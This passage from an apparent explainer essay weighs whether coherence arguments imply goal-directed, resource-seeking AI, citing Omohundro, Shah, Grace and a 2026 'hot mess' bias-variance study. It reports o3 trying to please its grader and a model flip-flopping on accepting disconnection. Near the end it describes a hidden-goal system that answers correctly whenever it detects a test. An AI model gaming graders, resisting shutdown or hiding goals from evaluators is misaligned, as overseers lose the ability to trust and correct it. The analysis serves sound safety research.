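Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from the axioms. He also notes that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro therefore started from goal-directedness and argued toward expected-utility maximization, while many later writers have argued from expected-utility maximization to goal-directedness.

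The common worry that a powerful system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe has a similar gap. If the function assigns values to whole histories, a slight mistake might be giving a 1 instead of a 0 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. The worry makes sense for mistakes about something broad, such as what people value, but it then assumes that the agent already has broad goals.

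### Ruling out strange utility functions

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to look for that connection is to limit what utility can depend on.

Omohundro gives the example of a driver who circles between three cities. If the driver's utility depends only on the city and the petrol left, and more petrol is better, then driving all the way around always gives less utility than staying put, because the driver ends up in the same city with less petrol. Coherence then rules out the circling, but only because we have assumed that the driver wants petrol and doesn't enjoy the drive.

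Even a utility function over outcomes needs some such assumption. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything, including twitch, without breaking an axiom. Shah also sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility would depend only on snapshots of the world, which leave out much of what people care about. For instance, whether handing someone $10 repays a debt depends on what happened earlier.

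Another option is to allow only simple utility functions. If the robot followed random instructions that depended on all its earlier actions, its utility function for a single hour would need about a quintillion entries, because the number of possible sequences doubles every minute. A utility function that gives one point for each game of chess won can be described in a few words. Shah himself expects an agent that contains an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since the function would have to be fairly simple.

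But two simple goals can differ in whether they give an agent a reason to plan ahead. If the robot's battery lasts an hour, an agent that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would stop to recharge, and it might go to great lengths to protect its power supply. An agent that cared only about twitching right now would have no reason to do either.

Bales similarly concludes that the expected-utility model becomes informative once we can say something about the agent's utilities and probabilities. Probabilities matter because an agent that spends all its money on lottery tickets might be sure of winning. Suppose we know that a trading program values every dollar equally and estimates probabilities accurately. The model predicts that it will take a 60% chance of $10 over a sure $5. If we knew only that the program was coherent, we couldn't predict which it would choose.

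That knowledge can't come from the axioms. Bales suggests studying current training methods, if future systems will descend from them, or arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple utility functions because these are easier to compute. Needing this extra knowledge makes the forecast less attractive, since its appeal was that it seemed to predict the behavior of future machines from very few assumptions.

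Whether an agent would seek resources depends particularly on the scope of its goal. Bales considers a utility function that gives 1 for each chess game the agent wins, at any time or place, with no upper limit. Such an agent could always use more computers and would have a reason to keep itself running. The Go program KataGo comes close to maximizing expected utility, but its goal covers only the current game, and it has no use for anything outside the board. The two could be equally coherent, so coherence can't explain why only one of them would seek resources.

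Bales therefore wonders whether knowing an AI's goals would tell us more than the expected-utility model does. He would still use the model alongside others, including game theory and looser ideas of what it means to pursue a goal.

### A push in one direction

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that coherence rules out no behavior but argues that it can make some kinds of behavior more likely. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior.

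In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could suppose the program likes this exact sequence of purchases. But if it favors better memberships and lower prices but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

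Grace then considers how an incoherent agent would change if it became coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15. It would sell a red ball for 10 blue ones and buy it back for 15, losing five. Once coherent, it will probably value a red ball at about 12 blue ones. It is much less likely to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades. It will also waste fewer balls and so get more of what it already wanted. A company similarly wastes effort when it goes through three chief executives with different plans. Grace concludes that agents generally become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, though she presents this as a plausible guess.

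This seems right, but the agent in the example wanted balls before anyone made it coherent. Coherence made it better at pursuing that goal. It didn't need coherence to have the goal, since people build companies and win wars while violating independence.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the push toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still choose inconsistently between gambles like those for $1 million and $5 million. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Grace says the push could often be too weak to matter. It can change an agent without outside help only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic chance of a large enough loss, treats that loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Such a loss is less likely when exploitation is costly.

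Developers can also push an agent toward their own values rather than toward coherence. Grace describes an agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays. This is coherent, because a red ball on Tuesday can count as a different thing from a red ball on Wednesday. But if its owner has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have done worse than they could have. The owner then has a reason to retrain the agent to match the owner's values, which may or may not involve far-reaching goals.

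### The hot mess forecast

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured the opposite, that as agents become more intelligent, their behavior becomes less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal. A very capable AI might then be a "hot mess" that keeps undermining itself.

*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests that the capability an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. With made-up numbers, an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 20% of it coherently brings 20 to the goal, so it is less effective than an agent with a capability of 50 that applies 60% and brings 30. The paper therefore predicts that harms resembling industrial accidents or misinformation are more likely than a single AI taking over in pursuit of the wrong goal.

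His evidence was a small survey. Four people listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six, who didn't know the hypothesis, ranked them by coherence. Within each of three groups (living creatures, AI models and organizations), those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The survey measures opinions. One of its questions was how well a single fixed utility function explains each entity's behavior. By Shah's argument, the strict answer is "perfectly" for all 60 entities, so the raters must have had a looser idea of a goal in mind. They may also have found an ant's aims easier to sum up than a government's because they knew much less about the ant.

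### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for more direct evidence. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the resulting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Their main measure is variance as a share of total error. For example, one of their benchmarks has models repair real software, which passes or fails a set of automatic tests. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a single test gives these figures:

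| Passes in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

They also used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about AI risk, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which are all from 2025 and well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

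The variance share rose as the models reasoned more or took more actions. But for the multiple-choice questions on AI risk, the researchers reported only the sets that showed a noticeable trend. They picked one question about disconnection as an extreme case, and Sonnet 4's answers to it switched back and forth in almost every attempt.

Models reason longer on harder questions, and difficulty could explain the pattern, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a much higher variance share, although they were about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share for every model except Sonnet 4. So long reasoning may be more a sign that a model is unsure than the cause of its scattered answers. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments don't establish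 the paper's conclusion.

Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though the results were very noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on those questions, but Llama 3 models didn't.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the model has become less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.08 and 0.12. The variance share rises from 40% to 60%, although the larger model is more accurate and its answers vary less.

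Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew roughly a hundredfold, to about 5 million parameters, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Developers can reduce variance by running a model several times and averaging its answers. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. If squared bias were 0.04 and variance 0.16, averaging 16 answers would cut the variance to 0.01 and variance's share of the error from 80% to 20%. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average over repeated attempts when its first action is irreversible, such as deleting a customer's files.

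### Scattered errors and inconsistent preferences

Hägele and colleagues conclude that as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer, incoherence increasingly dominates models' failures. Incoherence in this sense is variance in errors, which differs from inconsistency in preferences. An archer whose arrows land all around the bullseye has high variance but a clear preference for hitting it. An agent can also have inconsistent preferences without any variance, if it always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

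The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The full paper uses "error-incoherence", which is less likely to be confused with the kind of incoherence that money-pump arguments describe.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the related objection that the paper's measure of incoherence ignores how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, would count as extremely coherent.

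The software example has the same problem. For a single test, the variance share equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from 50% to 90% becomes more "incoherent" by this measure. Across many tests, the share also depends on how the failures are spread, so this effect can't explain all of the findings. In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a reader asks how more capable agents could be getting less coherent when AI companies are eager for their agents to stay coherent over longer and longer tasks. Part of the answer is that an agent can fail less often while a larger share of its remaining failures is due to chance.

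Bias doesn't have to come from a wrong goal either. KataGo kept losing to the same trick, a very consistent error, even though it was trying to win. The variance may also have several sources. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and need different fixes.

Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks rewarded roughly the right thing, but they worry about models trained on a badly chosen objective. As those models improved, the error from the objective would come to dominate because the other sources of error would shrink. Their framework therefore allows for capable systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal.

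### What each view leads us to expect

The views make different predictions about behavior that people could observe:

| | Do its aims carry across situations? | Does it seek resources? | What do its failures look like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's forecast | Yes, in nearly all of them | Yes, for almost any goal | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal |
| Shah on coherence alone | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
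| Grace's push | Somewhat more as it becomes more coherent | Somewhat more, if it already has goals | Somewhat more like pursuit of a goal |
| Hot mess | Less on long, hard tasks | Not persistently | Accidents |

The evidence on whether aims carry over between settings is mixed. The late version of o3 tried to please its grader in quite different tests, but the models in the writing competition worked no harder for the causes they ranked highest. The first result came from reinforcement learning and the second from utilities fitted to survey answers, so an AI's training may be a better guide to its aims than its answers to pairwise questions.

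The scope of an AI's goal is probably a better guide than its coherence to whether it will seek resources. An assistant whose goal ends when it has booked a flight has little use for a second data center, but one that tries to maximize a company's profits indefinitely might use one, even if its preferences contain a few cycles.

Developers can run a task again to find out whether a failure was an accident. An accident will often disappear or take a different form. If the failure keeps coming back, it could reflect a wrong goal or a blind spot like KataGo's, and giving the system the missing facts might show which. A system with a hidden goal would be much harder to catch, because it could give the right answers whenever it detected signs of a test, and the test results would then show neither bias nor variance. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the experiments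 basically exclude such systems by assumption.
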